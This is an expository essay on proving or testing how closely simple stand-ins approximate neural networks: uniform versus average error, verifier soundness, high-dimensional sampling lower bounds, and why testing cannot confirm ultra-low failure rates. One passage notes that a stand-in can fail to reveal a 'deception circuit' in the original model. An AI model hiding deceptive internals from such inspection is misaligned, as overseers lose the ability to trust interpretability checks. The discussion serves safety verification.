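# Provably correct and ultra-reliable approximation of high-dimensional machine learning models, and how it can be verified

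## What a guaranteed approximation of a model is

A guaranteed approximation of a machine learning model is a simpler function together with a proved limit on how much its outputs differ from the model's. The model might be an image classifier with millions of learned numbers, or a language model with billions. The simpler function might be a smaller network, a short program or a set of features that people can read. A person or another program can sometimes check a small function completely, which nobody can do for a large network by reading its numbers. The results of that check apply to the large model only if the two functions agree, so the guarantee has to state how closely they agree as a number.

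Engineers ask for that number with one of two guarantees. A provably correct approximation stays within its limit on every input in a stated set. An ultra-reliable one may exceed the limit, but so rarely (say, once in a billion uses) that ordinary testing cannot confirm the rate.

### The model f and the stand-in g

Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, treats a neural network as a graph of simple operations that together compute a function from one list of real numbers to another. Call that function f and let d be the number of inputs. For a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, d is 784. A typical layer multiplies the inputs by learned weights, adds learned constants, and replaces every negative result with zero:

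hᵢ = max(wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢ_d x_d + bᵢ, 0)

The operation max(z, 0) is called ReLU, for rectified linear unit. A deep network feeds the values hᵢ into another layer of the same form, and so on. With d = 2, two units are enough to compute |x₁ − x₂|. One unit has weights (1, −1), the other has weights (−1, 1), the constants are zero, and the network adds the results to get max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + max(x₂ − x₁, 0). Every ReLU is zero on one side of a boundary and sloped on the other, so f consists of flat pieces that meet at creases.

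The approximation g is any simpler function of the same inputs. Interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, relies heavily on such functions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. Researchers often get this knowledge from an approximation, because single neurons in a language model respond to unrelated things. They train an interpretable replacement network, a sparse network that mimics part of the model through features people can label, and study those features. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) stresses that what they learn this way is only as trustworthy as the approximation is faithful to the model.

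A simplified model can match the original on familiar inputs and still differ from it on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers (the architecture behind language models) on strings of balanced brackets, then simplified the vectors that determine which earlier symbols the model attends to. When they reduced those vectors to four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, the original stayed almost perfect, but the simplified model deviated considerably. A different simplification, which forced all attention onto a single symbol, did slightly better than the original on strings nested deeper than any in training, so anyone using it to judge the original would have overrated the original.

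### Three claims that sound alike

"g approximates f" can mean any of the following. D stands for a probability distribution over inputs, X for a set of them.

- Uniform error at most δ on X: |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ for every x in X.
- Failure probability at most p under D: for x drawn from D, the chance that |f(x) − g(x)| > δ is at most p.
- Average error at most a under D: for x drawn from D, the expected value of |f(x) − g(x)| is at most a.

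A uniform bound of δ implies the other two bounds, with p = 0 and a = δ, provided that D only produces inputs in X. An average bound also limits how often large errors occur. If errors larger than δ occur on a fraction p of inputs, they contribute at least pδ to the average, so p ≤ a/δ by Markov's inequality. Neither an average bound nor a probability bound implies a uniform bound on its own.

A one-input network is enough to see why. Let

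f(x) = 1000 · [max(x − 0.499, 0) − 2·max(x − 0.5, 0) + max(x − 0.501, 0)]

for x between 0 and 1. This function is zero everywhere except for a narrow spike around 0.5, where it climbs to 1. Take g(x) = 0 as the approximation. Under uniformly random inputs the average error is the area of the spike, 0.001. For δ = 0.1 the failure probability is 0.0018. The uniform error is 1, which is as large as f ever gets. Making the spike a thousand times narrower and steeper drives the average error down to one in a million and leaves the uniform error at 1.

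Ordinary training produces milder versions of the same problem. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) fitted a network to a thousand samples of a wavy function of one variable. The average error was 0.0028 and the largest was 0.19, nearly seventy times as much. They name the settings where only the largest error is an adequate measure: security, where an attacker may search for inputs with large errors, and any use in which the inputs come from a different distribution than the one used to measure the error. In the second case, as in the bracket experiments, the D in the claim no longer describes the inputs the model receives.

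### What carries over from g to f

Albarghouthi gives, as an example of a safety property, a robot in a plant that must not exceed a speed limit near human workers. Let f(x) be the speed the network commands when the sensors read x, and let the limit be 1.5 metres per second. Suppose someone has proved that |f − g| ≤ 0.2 on the set X of possible readings, and that g never goes above 1.3 there. Then for every x in X

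f(x) = g(x) + (f(x) − g(x)) ≤ 1.3 + 0.2 = 1.5.

The general transfer rule, which has the same one-line proof, is that if |f − g| ≤ δ and g ≤ c − δ on X, then f ≤ c on X.

The rule is inconclusive when g is within δ of c. If g reaches 1.4 for some reading, for example, f could be anywhere between 1.2 and 1.6, so the rule can't establish whether f stays below c. Wherever g exceeds c + δ, f is certain to exceed c. For a classifier that computes one score per class, with an error of at most δ on each score, the winning class under g has to lead by more than 2δ to guarantee that f picks it too, since the leader's true score may be δ lower and the runner-up's δ higher. For the spike above, where δ is 1, the rule with g = 0 proves only that f stays below 1, which doesn't help anyone worried about the spike.

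There is a probabilistic version. Whenever f(x) > c, either g missed f by more than δ or g(x) itself lay above c − δ; had neither happened, the argument above would give f(x) ≤ c. The chance that at least one of two events happens is at most the sum of their chances, so

P(f > c) ≤ P(|f − g| > δ) + P(g > c − δ).

Both terms must refer to the same D, and the larger one dominates. Suppose a careful analysis of g puts P(g > c − δ) at one in a billion, but the evidence that g tracks f only supports a mismatch rate of one in a thousand. The bound on f is then about one in a thousand, so nearly all the precision in the analysis of g is wasted. A small average error between f and g is not enough to fix this, because Markov's inequality with δ = 0.1 guarantees a mismatch rate of one in a billion only if the average error is at most 0.0000000001.

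The rule also covers only outputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss a researcher who searches a stand-in for a "deception circuit", a set of components that together produce deceptive behaviour, and finds none. The model may still have one, because two networks can produce the same outputs by different internal algorithms. This is true even of a perfect match with δ = 0. Applying the comparison to parts of the model partly addresses the problem. Ladner and Althoff set a uniform error bound for the replacement of each layer, so a statement about the values a layer passes on transfers to the model, though a statement about how the layer computes them still does not.

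### Specifications, verifiers and access

A specification states precisely which outputs are allowed for which inputs, as in "f ≤ 1.5 for every sensor reading in X". In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) express the verification problem as a condition on the inputs and a condition describing unsafe outputs, and ask whether any input that meets the first produces an output that meets the second. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the same format in their report on the annual competition for verification tools, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, where each problem consists of a network, an input condition, an output condition and a time limit. In a typical problem, the tool must determine whether the network's decision on an image of a handwritten digit stays the same for every input within distance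 ε of that image, a property called local robustness. The claim |f − g| ≤ δ on X is also a specification, for a combined network that runs f and g side by side and subtracts their outputs.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network meets a specification or to find an input that violates it. It answers "true", "false" or "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never answers "true" for a false property. Soundness alone doesn't make a verifier useful, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always finds a proof or a counterexample. Definitions of completeness vary, however. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every true property. By that definition, a search for counterexamples that returns "true" whenever it finds none is complete,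 even though it is unsound because it may miss one.

For a safety claim, soundness matters more. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) treats it as a requirement of every formal method. Many sound tools work by over-approximation: they compute a set guaranteed to contain everything the program can do, then check that set. If the set is safe, so is the program. If it includes unsafe behavior, the alarm may be false, because the program may never behave that way. The band from g − δ to g + δ over-approximates f in this sense. Urban and Miné contrast over-approximation with verifying a simplified model built by hand. Such a model is like g without a guaranteed error bound δ, so a proof about it may not hold for the original system.

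Everything above treats f as a function on real numbers, but a deployed network rounds at every step. Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can be sound for the real-number function and still be wrong about the program that runs.

What an analyst can establish also depends on access. Black-box access means choosing inputs and seeing outputs, while white-box access also includes the weights. A thousand random queries all miss the spike with probability 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5%, and in that case every output is zero and g = 0 fits the data perfectly. An analyst with the weights can see that the function bends only at 0.499, 0.5 and 0.501. A function made of straight pieces reaches its maximum at a bend or at an end of the interval, so five evaluations give the exact maximum. Large networks have far too many bends to list, but verifiers also have white-box access, and in the competition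 each tool receives the complete network file. The theorems of Berner and colleagues, by contrast, concern black-box access, including strategies that choose each new query based on earlier answers.

### The sine function and the photograph

Samples of a function can guarantee a bound on the error between them only when combined with another fact about the function. For example, the second derivative of the sine never exceeds 1 in size. A standard result on interpolation limits the error of joining tabulated values by straight lines to h²/8 times the largest size of the second derivative, where h is the spacing. With h = 0.01, the error is at most 0.0000125 everywhere. A table of 630 values covers a full period, and periodicity extends the bound to every other real number.

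The same method works on the function that Berner and colleagues used, log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x). Its second derivative stays below 2,525 in absolute value, so on an interval of length one, a thousand equally spaced samples joined by straight lines are guaranteed to be within about 0.0003 of the function. Their trained network, with the same number of samples, missed by up to 0.19 and had no guarantee. The difference is that the straight-line method uses a known bound on curvature. Berner and colleagues similarly note that m samples determine a polynomial exactly if its degree is known to be less than m, because that knowledge rules out every other kind of function.

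Image classification has neither a formula nor a ready-made bound. Albarghouthi recalls that Alan Turing proved a factorial program correct in 1949, which was possible because the factorial has a definition. Nobody has a mathematical definition of a photograph with a cat in it, so a cat detector can't be proved correct in the same way. But the trained detector f is itself a well-defined function, so the claim that g stays within δ of f is either true or false. Proving that claim shows that g is close to f, even on images that f classifies wrongly.

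To check for mistakes, people write partial specifications, such as that a change too small to notice should not alter the label, or that an aircraft should turn right when an intruder approaches from the left. It is a separate problem to determine how much of the intended behaviour these specifications capture. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) argue in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* that when a system learns its rules from data, the specification must also cover the data and the learning process. They warn that an algorithm can work as it was trained to and still not behave as its makers intended.

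The bound that turns samples of the sine into a certificate can be found in a textbook, but a bound for a trained network with hundreds of inputs has to be worked out. There are three approaches. One is to sample the model's behaviour on inputs drawn from D, which can give an upper bound on the probability of failure. Another is to prove a bound, usually with a sound verifier that analyses the weights, which can cover every input in X. Researchers have also begun to derive unproven estimates from the weights, hoping to measure failures too rare to show up in samples.

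## Why worst-case accuracy gets expensive as inputs gain dimensions

A table of 630 values is enough to approximate the sine function with a guaranteed error bound because the sine has one input and a known limit on its curvature. A table can give the same kind of guarantee for a function of many inputs if the function's curvature also has a known limit. But the table has to cover the whole input space, so its size grows exponentially with the number of inputs, d.

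### Counting the queries

Let X be the cube [0,1]^d, so each input has d coordinates between 0 and 1. Measure the distance ‖x − y‖ between two inputs by the largest difference in any one coordinate (the sup-norm distance). Suppose f changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, so |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖x − y‖. An analyst knows this and can query f but not look inside it. The analyst wants a g with uniform error at most 0.1.

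Cutting each axis into five intervals of length 0.2 divides X into 5^d small cubes, and we can query f at the centre of each one. No point in a small cube is more than 0.1 from its centre, so if g takes f's value at the centre throughout the cube, g is never off by more than 0.1. This takes 5 queries for one input, 125 for three and 3,125 for five. A 28-by-28-pixel picture has 784 inputs, so it would take 5^784 queries, or about 10^548.

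No cleverer choice of points does better. The inputs within 0.1 of a query fill a cube of side 0.2, which has volume 0.2^d. Fewer than 5^d such cubes have a total volume below 1, so they leave at least one input x* uncovered. Now take the function that gives the distance to the nearest of the query points x₁, …, xₙ:

h(x) = min(‖x − x₁‖, …, ‖x − xₙ‖)

The function h changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, is zero at every query, and exceeds 0.1 at x*. The function −h has the same properties, except that it is below −0.1 at x*. Whether f is h or −h, the analyst sees only zeros and has to return the same g. The two functions differ by more than 0.2 at x*, so g is off by more than 0.1 there for at least one of them. Krieg and Ullrich (2026) call h a fooling function in *Approximation of Functions*, a survey of what samples can and cannot determine.

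In high dimensions, even a huge number of queries barely improves the error guarantee. One query at the centre of X guarantees an error of at most 0.5. After a billion queries in 784 dimensions, some input is still at least 0.486 away from all of them, so the guaranteed bound can't be below 0.486.

Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help either. If every answer is zero, the adaptive method's query points are fixed, and h can be built to equal zero at all of them. Choosing queries at random helps little. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, prove that for any N query points, a location drawn uniformly from the cube is at least 50% likely to be more than N^(−1/d)/4 from all of them. Any such method therefore misses a narrow bump at a random location at least half the time.

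Starting with a finished g and only checking it doesn't help either. Suppose g = 0 and every query of f returns zero. The analyst can conclude that |f| ≤ 0.1 everywhere only if every input lies within 0.1 of a query, which again takes 5^d queries.

Approximating a function of d inputs to within ε everywhere takes about (K/2ε)^d queries if the function changes by up to K per unit of distance. If K is no larger than 2ε, a single query is enough. Above that, doubling K or halving ε multiplies the number of queries by 2^d.

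### Smoother functions

The fooling function h has sharp creases, but the problem is also hard for functions that are smooth under the usual definitions. Krieg and Ullrich report a 2017 theorem by Hinrichs, Novak, Ullrich and Woźniakowski about functions whose partial derivatives up to order s never exceed 1 in size. Without random queries, estimating the average value of such a function over the cube to within ε takes on the order of (c·d/ε)^(d/s) queries, where c depends on s. For any fixed s, this grows faster than exponentially in d. Recovering the whole function with uniform error ε takes at least as many queries, since the average of an accurate g is also an accurate estimate of the function's average.

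In 2009, Erich Novak and Henryk Woźniakowski studied the case where f has partial derivatives of every order, and f and all these derivatives stay between −1 and 1. The constant guess g = 0 then has an error of at most 1 without any queries. They proved that improving on that guarantee, by ensuring any error below 1, takes at least 2^⌊d/2⌋ queries, where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. With 784 inputs, this is about 10^118 queries.

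Krieg and Ullrich sketch the proof, which counts equations, whereas the covering argument counted volumes. It groups the inputs into m = ⌊d/2⌋ pairs and adds up each pair, so t₁ = x₁ + x₂, t₂ = x₃ + x₄, and so on. It then uses functions such as 3 + 2t₁ − t₁t₃, which are sums of products of different t's. There are 2^m possible products, so such a function has 2^m free coefficients. Requiring it to be zero at n query points gives n linear equations. If n is less than 2^m, there are more unknowns than equations, so some non-zero function satisfies them all, and it can be rescaled so that its largest absolute value is 1. The pairing keeps its derivatives within the limit. The function is linear in each t, which runs from 0 to 2, and a straight line that stays between −1 and 1 over an interval of length 2 has a slope of at most 1 in absolute value. The function and its negative are therefore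 both in the class, and every query returns zero for both.

The result depends on how the derivatives are limited. Jan Vybíral showed in 2014 that under a different limit, on a weighted sum of the derivatives of each order, the effort needed to approximate infinitely smooth functions does not grow exponentially with dimension. Krieg and Ullrich therefore reject the general claim that smoothness doesn't help, though they expect assumptions about structure to help more.

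### Networks of known size

The problem remains even when the analyst knows much more about f than a limit on its slope, such as that it is a ReLU network with a given number of layers and units. These networks can also form isolated bumps. As in the earlier one-input example, three ReLU units per input produce a spike of height 1 in that input. Adding the d spikes, subtracting d − 1 and applying one more ReLU gives a function that is positive only where every input is inside its own spike, which means inside one small cube, and zero everywhere else.

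Berner and colleagues turned this construction into a bound. Consider all ReLU networks with d inputs, L layers of at most 3d units, and weights and constants no larger than c. Any method that recovers every one of them to within 1/1024 on the whole cube needs at least

m ≥ (2 · c^L · (3d)^(L−2))^d

samples. For d = 15, c = 2 and L = 7 this is about 10^160, although a network of that shape has only 11,116 weights and constants. The bound also holds for methods that pick their queries adaptively or at random.

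That figure is so large partly because the networks' outputs can be large. With weights of size 2, some networks in the class produce values above ten trillion, which makes 1/1024 a very strict tolerance. For networks with small weights, the theorem is much weaker. If the squared weights in each layer sum to at most 1, and so do the squared constants, it requires more than one sample only when ε is below 1/(768d), or about 0.0000017 for 784 inputs. The exponent, however, is the same at every scale. The bound on the error shrinks like m^(−1/d), so halving it with 15 inputs takes 32,768 times as many samples. Berner and colleagues also proved an upper bound of this form, using the fact that the sizes of the weights limit how steep a network can be, so it can be approximated from samples on a grid. They suspect that neither bound is the best possible.

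The paper proves that every method fails on some network in the class, but it leaves open whether methods fail on typical networks. A g fitted to samples of an ordinary trained model may well be accurate everywhere, but the samples can't prove it.

Later work by Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner extends this result. They consider functions that networks can approximate with an error of n^(−α), where n is the number of non-zero weights. If α is 10, doubling the number of weights cuts the error about a thousandfold. But however large α is, the uniform error that a method can guarantee from N samples falls no faster than N^(−1/d) for inputs of dimension d. When the input is itself a function, such as the starting state of a physical simulation, d is in effect infinite, and they prove that the guaranteed uniform error then falls more slowly than any power of N.

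The smooth activation function tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, needed a different argument because a tanh network cannot be exactly zero across a region unless it is zero everywhere. Grohs and Trödler (2026), in *Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision*, assume that the computer rounds very small values to zero. In their example, the network has 15 inputs, 12 layers of up to 45 units and weights up to 2, and the computer rounds values below 10^(−69) to zero. Even 10^71 samples then leave a worst-case error of at least 0.49. The rounding assumption is mild, since ordinary 32-bit numbers already turn anything much below 10^(−45) into zero.

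In November 2026 the same two mathematicians published a seemingly opposite result in *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks* (Grohs and Trödler, 2026). They proved that for a tanh network with P weights and constants, almost any 2P + 1 query points determine the whole function if the answers are exact. The 12-layer network above would need only 42,933 queries. They also proved a stability bound for networks with no redundant units and with weights in a closed, bounded set. If two such networks differ by at most η at the query points, they differ by at most η/δ everywhere, for some positive number δ.

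The two papers are compatible because δ can be extremely small. The June paper shows that for any set of up to 10^71 query points, there are two networks that differ by no more than 2·10^(−69) at every query and by about 0.5 somewhere else. If a set of weights includes such a pair, or close copies without redundant units, δ can't be much more than 4·10^(−69). An error in the seventieth decimal place of an answer could then matter. The November theorem only shows that δ is above zero, so its practical value depends on finding sets of networks with a much larger δ. Its guarantee for the fitting algorithms also holds only if they start close to the right weights.

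### Why average error is cheaper

As the one-input spike showed, a narrow bump adds little to the average error. For ReLU networks, this makes average accuracy much easier to achieve than worst-case accuracy. Berner and colleagues cite standard results in learning theory showing that the number of samples needed for a small mean-square error grows only polynomially with d.

A counting argument explains why allowing errors on a small fraction of inputs reduces the number of samples needed. If each weight and constant in the network with 11,116 of them is stored in 32 bits, there are at most 2^355,712 different networks, and f is one of them. A candidate network is bad if it differs from f by more than δ on over 1% of inputs drawn from D. The chance that one bad candidate agrees with f to within δ on m random samples from D is at most 0.99^m. The chance that at least one bad candidate does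 so is at most 2^355,712 · 0.99^m, which is negligible for m = 25 million. So any network that fits 25 million random samples to within δ almost certainly has a mismatch rate of 1% or less. The dimension d affects this bound only through the number of weights. Finding a network that fits all the samples may still be computationally infeasible, as Berner and colleagues note.

The argument relies on f coming from a limited list. For the full class of functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance, Krieg and Ullrich show that estimating even the average value of f takes at least (1/(8ε))^d queries if the query points are fixed in advance and ε is below 1/8. The fooling function h is large over much of the cube, so missing it also affects the average. When the task is only to estimate an average, random queries avoid this limit. If |f − g| never exceeds 1 and the analyst chooses g before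 sampling, the average of |f − g| over 10,000 random inputs is typically within 0.01 of the true average error, whatever the dimension.

Berner and colleagues also looked for the gap in practice. They generated 40 random "teacher" networks for each setting and trained "student" networks to imitate them from samples. The 8,640 runs used one or three inputs and between 100 and 100,000 samples. The largest errors were clearly above the average errors, and with one input they seemed to stop improving as the number of samples increased. In one case with 100 samples, the teacher had spikes that fell between the samples, and the largest error was 0.0027 while the average was 0.00024. These runs confirm the mechanism, but because they used far fewer than 784 inputs, they provide little evidence of how often large models have such spikes.

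### Assumptions that reduce the cost

Andrew Barron identified a class of functions that avoids exponential growth with the input dimension d when only average error matters. These Barron functions are combinations of waves whose strengths, each multiplied by one plus the wave's frequency, have a finite total. Barron proved that a network with one hidden layer of n units can approximate such a function with a root-mean-square error proportional to n^(−1/2), an exponent that doesn't depend on d.

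*L^p sampling numbers for the Fourier-analytic Barron space* (Voigtlaender, 2022) determines how accurately these functions can be recovered from samples. Apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on d, the best root-mean-square error from m samples is m^(−1/2−1/d), and the best uniform (worst-case) error is m^(−1/d). With 784 inputs, halving the root-mean-square error takes about four times as many samples, while halving the uniform error takes 2^784 times as many. Even under Barron's assumption, then, the number of samples needed to halve the worst-case error grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

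This is surprising because Barron functions have short descriptions. The number of bits needed to specify a g with a given uniform error grows at a rate that hardly depends on d, so an accurate and compact g exists, but we can't tell from samples which one it is. *Sampling and entropy numbers in the uniform norm* (Ullrich, 2025) proves that, for bounded convex classes, the error achievable with a given number of bits limits how large the error achievable with samples can be. Krieg and Ullrich show that polynomially many samples give uniform accuracy if the error achievable with n bits falls faster than 1/n by some fixed power, with a constant that grows only polynomially in d. For Barron functions with many inputs, that error falls roughly as n^(−1/2), which is too slow to meet this condition.

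Other assumptions do make the uniform error manageable. If f depends on only three of its 784 inputs and the analyst knows which three, the grid shrinks from 10^548 points to 125. *Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions* (Fornasier, Schnass and Vybiral, 2010) covers a more flexible case, in which f depends on a few weighted sums of the inputs and the analyst doesn't know the weights. The method queries f at random points and at a small step away from each to estimate the slope in random directions. It uses these estimates to recover the weighted sums, then samples f as a function of those few sums alone. The computation takes polynomial time in d, and the guarantee holds with high probability over the random queries.

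Fornasier and colleagues give an example that shows why the method needs further conditions. Let a be an unknown direction of length 1, and let f(x) = 8(a·x − 1/2)³ where a·x is above 1/2 and zero elsewhere. This function depends on a single weighted sum, and its slope changes continuously. On the sphere of inputs with length 1, it is zero except on a cap around a, where it rises to 1. In 784 dimensions the cap covers less than one part in 10^42 of the sphere. The number of such caps that fit on the sphere without overlapping grows exponentially with the dimension, and so does the number of queries needed to find the right one. Fornasier and colleagues exclude these functions by requiring f to have a substantial slope, averaged over the sphere, along each direction it depends on. They also require most of the weight in each sum to fall on a few input coordinates. A model that reacts strongly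 to a weighted sum at rare values and ignores it otherwise would violate the slope condition.

Assumptions about the inputs can also reduce the number of queries needed. Photographs, for example, may lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the cube of all possible pixel values. If k numbers between 0 and 1 generate every picture on that surface, and changing each number by at most δ changes each pixel by at most δ, then 5^k queries are enough for an error of at most 0.1 on the surface, or about 9.8 million queries for k = 10. For an input at distance η from the surface, the error bound rises to 0.1 + η, provided f still changes by at most 1 per unit of distance there.

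Queries on the surface constrain the model away from it only through the limit on the model's slope. In a collection of handwritten digits where the corner pixel is always black, the model could respond to a bright corner pixel in any way that limit allows, and queries on the surface would not reveal how. An attacker or a faulty camera can brighten that pixel.

### Checking the assumptions, and reading the weights

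Queries alone can't establish any of these assumptions. At every tested point, a network may have a gentle slope, ignore 781 of its inputs or depend on one weighted sum, and still have a bump elsewhere that violates the assumption. The assumption has to be justified by how the model was built or by its weights.

The weights give a limit on the slope, but often a loose one. In the two-unit network for |x₁ − x₂|, each unit has a slope of at most 2, so adding the two gives a limit of 4. The true limit is 2, because the two units are never active at the same time. Overestimating the slope by a factor of two makes the grid four times as large with two inputs, and about 10^236 times as large with 784.

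All the lower bounds above rest on two functions that give the same answers to every query. They apply only to an analyst who has nothing but those answers, so they don't cover one who can also read the weights. Other kinds of information can remove the exponential growth. *Tractability of Multivariate Problems for Standard and Linear Information* (Novak and Woźniakowski, 2015) studies mean-square approximation of functions in a standard Sobolev space, a class defined by limits on average slopes. The number of measurements needed grows exponentially with d if each measurement is a value of f at a point, but not if it can be any linear quantity, such as a weighted average of f over the whole cube. Krieg and Ullrich cite a proof by Robert Kunsch that, for uniform error, the infinitely smooth functions from the 2009 theorem remain exponentially hard to approximate even with arbitrary linear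 measurements, including adaptive and randomised ones.

A full set of weights provides more information than any number of such measurements, because it specifies f completely. For the one-input spike, knowing the weights reduced the search for the maximum to five evaluations. When the two networks are large, their weights still determine the largest value of |f − g| over X, but calculating it exactly can take exponential time.

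## How low a failure rate testing can establish

Testing a model on random inputs from a distribution D puts an upper bound on how often it fails under D. This is easier than establishing worst-case accuracy, which takes an exponential amount of work, because the bound depends on how many tests the model has passed and not on the number of input dimensions. But establishing a very low failure rate takes an impractical number of tests.

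### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that f fails on an input drawn from D. A failure can be any event that a tester can recognise, such as an output above the limit c or a mismatch |f(x) − g(x)| > δ. If the tester draws N inputs independently, the chance that f passes every test is

(1 − p)^N ≤ e^(−pN).

For pN = 3, the right-hand side is about 0.05. So if p were above 3/N, all N tests would pass less than 5% of the time, and a tester who sees no failures in N tests can state with 95% confidence that p is at most 3/N. A thousand tests without a failure give a bound of 0.003, and a million give 0.000003. At a failure rate of 0.000003, a service that answers a billion queries a day would fail 3,000 times a day on average.

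Requiring 99.9% confidence only raises the bound to 6.9/N, but each tenfold reduction in the bound takes ten times as many tests. A single failure among the N tests raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/N. Repairing the fault doesn't restore the old bound, because the repaired model is a new f that hasn't been tested.

Measuring a failure rate takes more samples than bounding it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of 10^(−5) with a standard error of 10^(−6) takes about ten million samples.

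By the same rule, confirming that a stand-in g differs from f on at most one input in a billion takes three billion comparisons of their outputs. Three billion direct tests of f would bound its failure rate just as tightly, so g saves no tests if sampling is the only evidence that the two functions match. It can still save labour, because a program can compare two outputs even when nobody knows which is right.

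### A billion hours

The best-known target for ultra-reliable systems comes from civil aviation, which allows fewer than 10^(−9) catastrophic failures per hour of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) support this strict target by pointing out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

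For failures that arrive at a constant hourly rate, the rule of three works with hours in place of tests. Testing to the aviation target therefore takes 3 × 10^9 failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would need about 340 years. The other targets below come from the same paper, by Littlewood and Strigini, and from their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*.

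| Target | Failure-free testing for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Best rate UK nuclear guidelines let assessors assume for safety software: 10^(−4) per demand | 30,000 demands |
| Protection system of the Sizewell B reactor: 10^(−7) per demand | 30 million demands |
| Protection system of the proposed UK EPR reactor: 10^(−9) per demand | 3 billion demands |
| Critical aircraft systems: 10^(−9) per hour | 340,000 years |
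| Processor for urban trains: 10^(−12) per hour | 340 million years |

The aviation rule exempted software faults from the 10^(−9) failure rate. Certifiers checked development practices and documentation instead, because they did not trust any available method to confirm such a low rate. Littlewood and Strigini objected that if an aircraft's risk analysis relies on 10^(−9), the figure has to cover every cause of failure, including software design faults.

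*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, examines ways to shorten the testing and finds none that work for flight control. Faster testing helps only when a system receives inputs rarely. If a system gets one input a day and a computer can test one every tenth of a second, testing for a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour mission takes about 1.3 years. A flight controller already handles ten inputs a second, so testing it at the same speed takes 1.14 million years.

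Another possible shortcut is to keep repairing the program and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as testers removed bugs. According to the fitted trend, testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining ones take longer to find, and fixing each one lowers the failure rate less.

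### Versions, beliefs and proofs

Hardware engineers reach very low failure rates by running redundant components. The software equivalent is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and they fail independently, two or more fail together about three times in 10^12 runs. At one run per second, the system's chance of failure is about 10^(−8) per hour. Butler and Finelli show that without independence, the chance for the same three versions could be anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour.

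The weak point is the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. Knight and Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. Testing can expose strong dependence, but ruling out a joint failure rate of 10^(−9) takes as long as testing the whole system to that level.

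Majority voting among repeated runs of one language model has a similar limit. Kim and colleagues found that voting removes random errors but not systematic ones. On one template for school arithmetic problems, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures were on problems containing the fraction 2/7.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered what prior belief could add. In a Bayesian analysis, an assessor starts with a probability distribution over the failure rate and updates it on the test results. If the assessor begins by treating all rates as equally plausible and then sees t₀ failure-free hours, the chance of surviving a further t hours is

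t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t = t₀, this probability is one half, so after a billion hours without failure, the chance of surviving another billion is only 50%. An optimistic prior raises the probability, but most of the confidence then comes from the prior rather than the test. In one of their examples, 1,000 failure-free hours are enough to give a 50% chance of surviving a million hours, but only if the assessor already put that chance at 46% before the test.

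A good record with earlier projects doesn't justify much optimism either. If a development method has met its target in all n past projects, and the assessor had no prior view of it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of missing the target is still one in twelve.

Conservative Bayesian methods don't require the assessor to specify a full prior distribution. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that a program contains no faults, but is unwilling to guess how the failure rate is distributed if it does. Even under the worst possible distribution, a program that passes N tests without failure has at least a 97% chance of passing another N, and at least a 90% chance of never failing. In their 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini favour using a "probability of perfection" in this way, because good practice and proofs are evidence that faults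 are absent, but provide little evidence for any particular non-zero failure rate. The 90% still needs support, and they complain that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Such confidence that there are no faults is also hard to defend for a language model that picks its words at random, since most outputs have some chance of appearing.

In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini accepted proof as evidence, with two reservations. A proof may contain an error, and it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match reality. They expected proofs to give nearly complete assurance one day for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no such problem at the time. They thought that combining proofs, tests and a good track record would support somewhat stronger claims but would not close a gap of several orders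 of magnitude. Butler and Finelli concluded that one must either lower the requirement or give up on confirming it by experiment. Littlewood and Strigini suggested a third option, adding separate safety mechanisms so that no single piece of software needs such a low failure rate.

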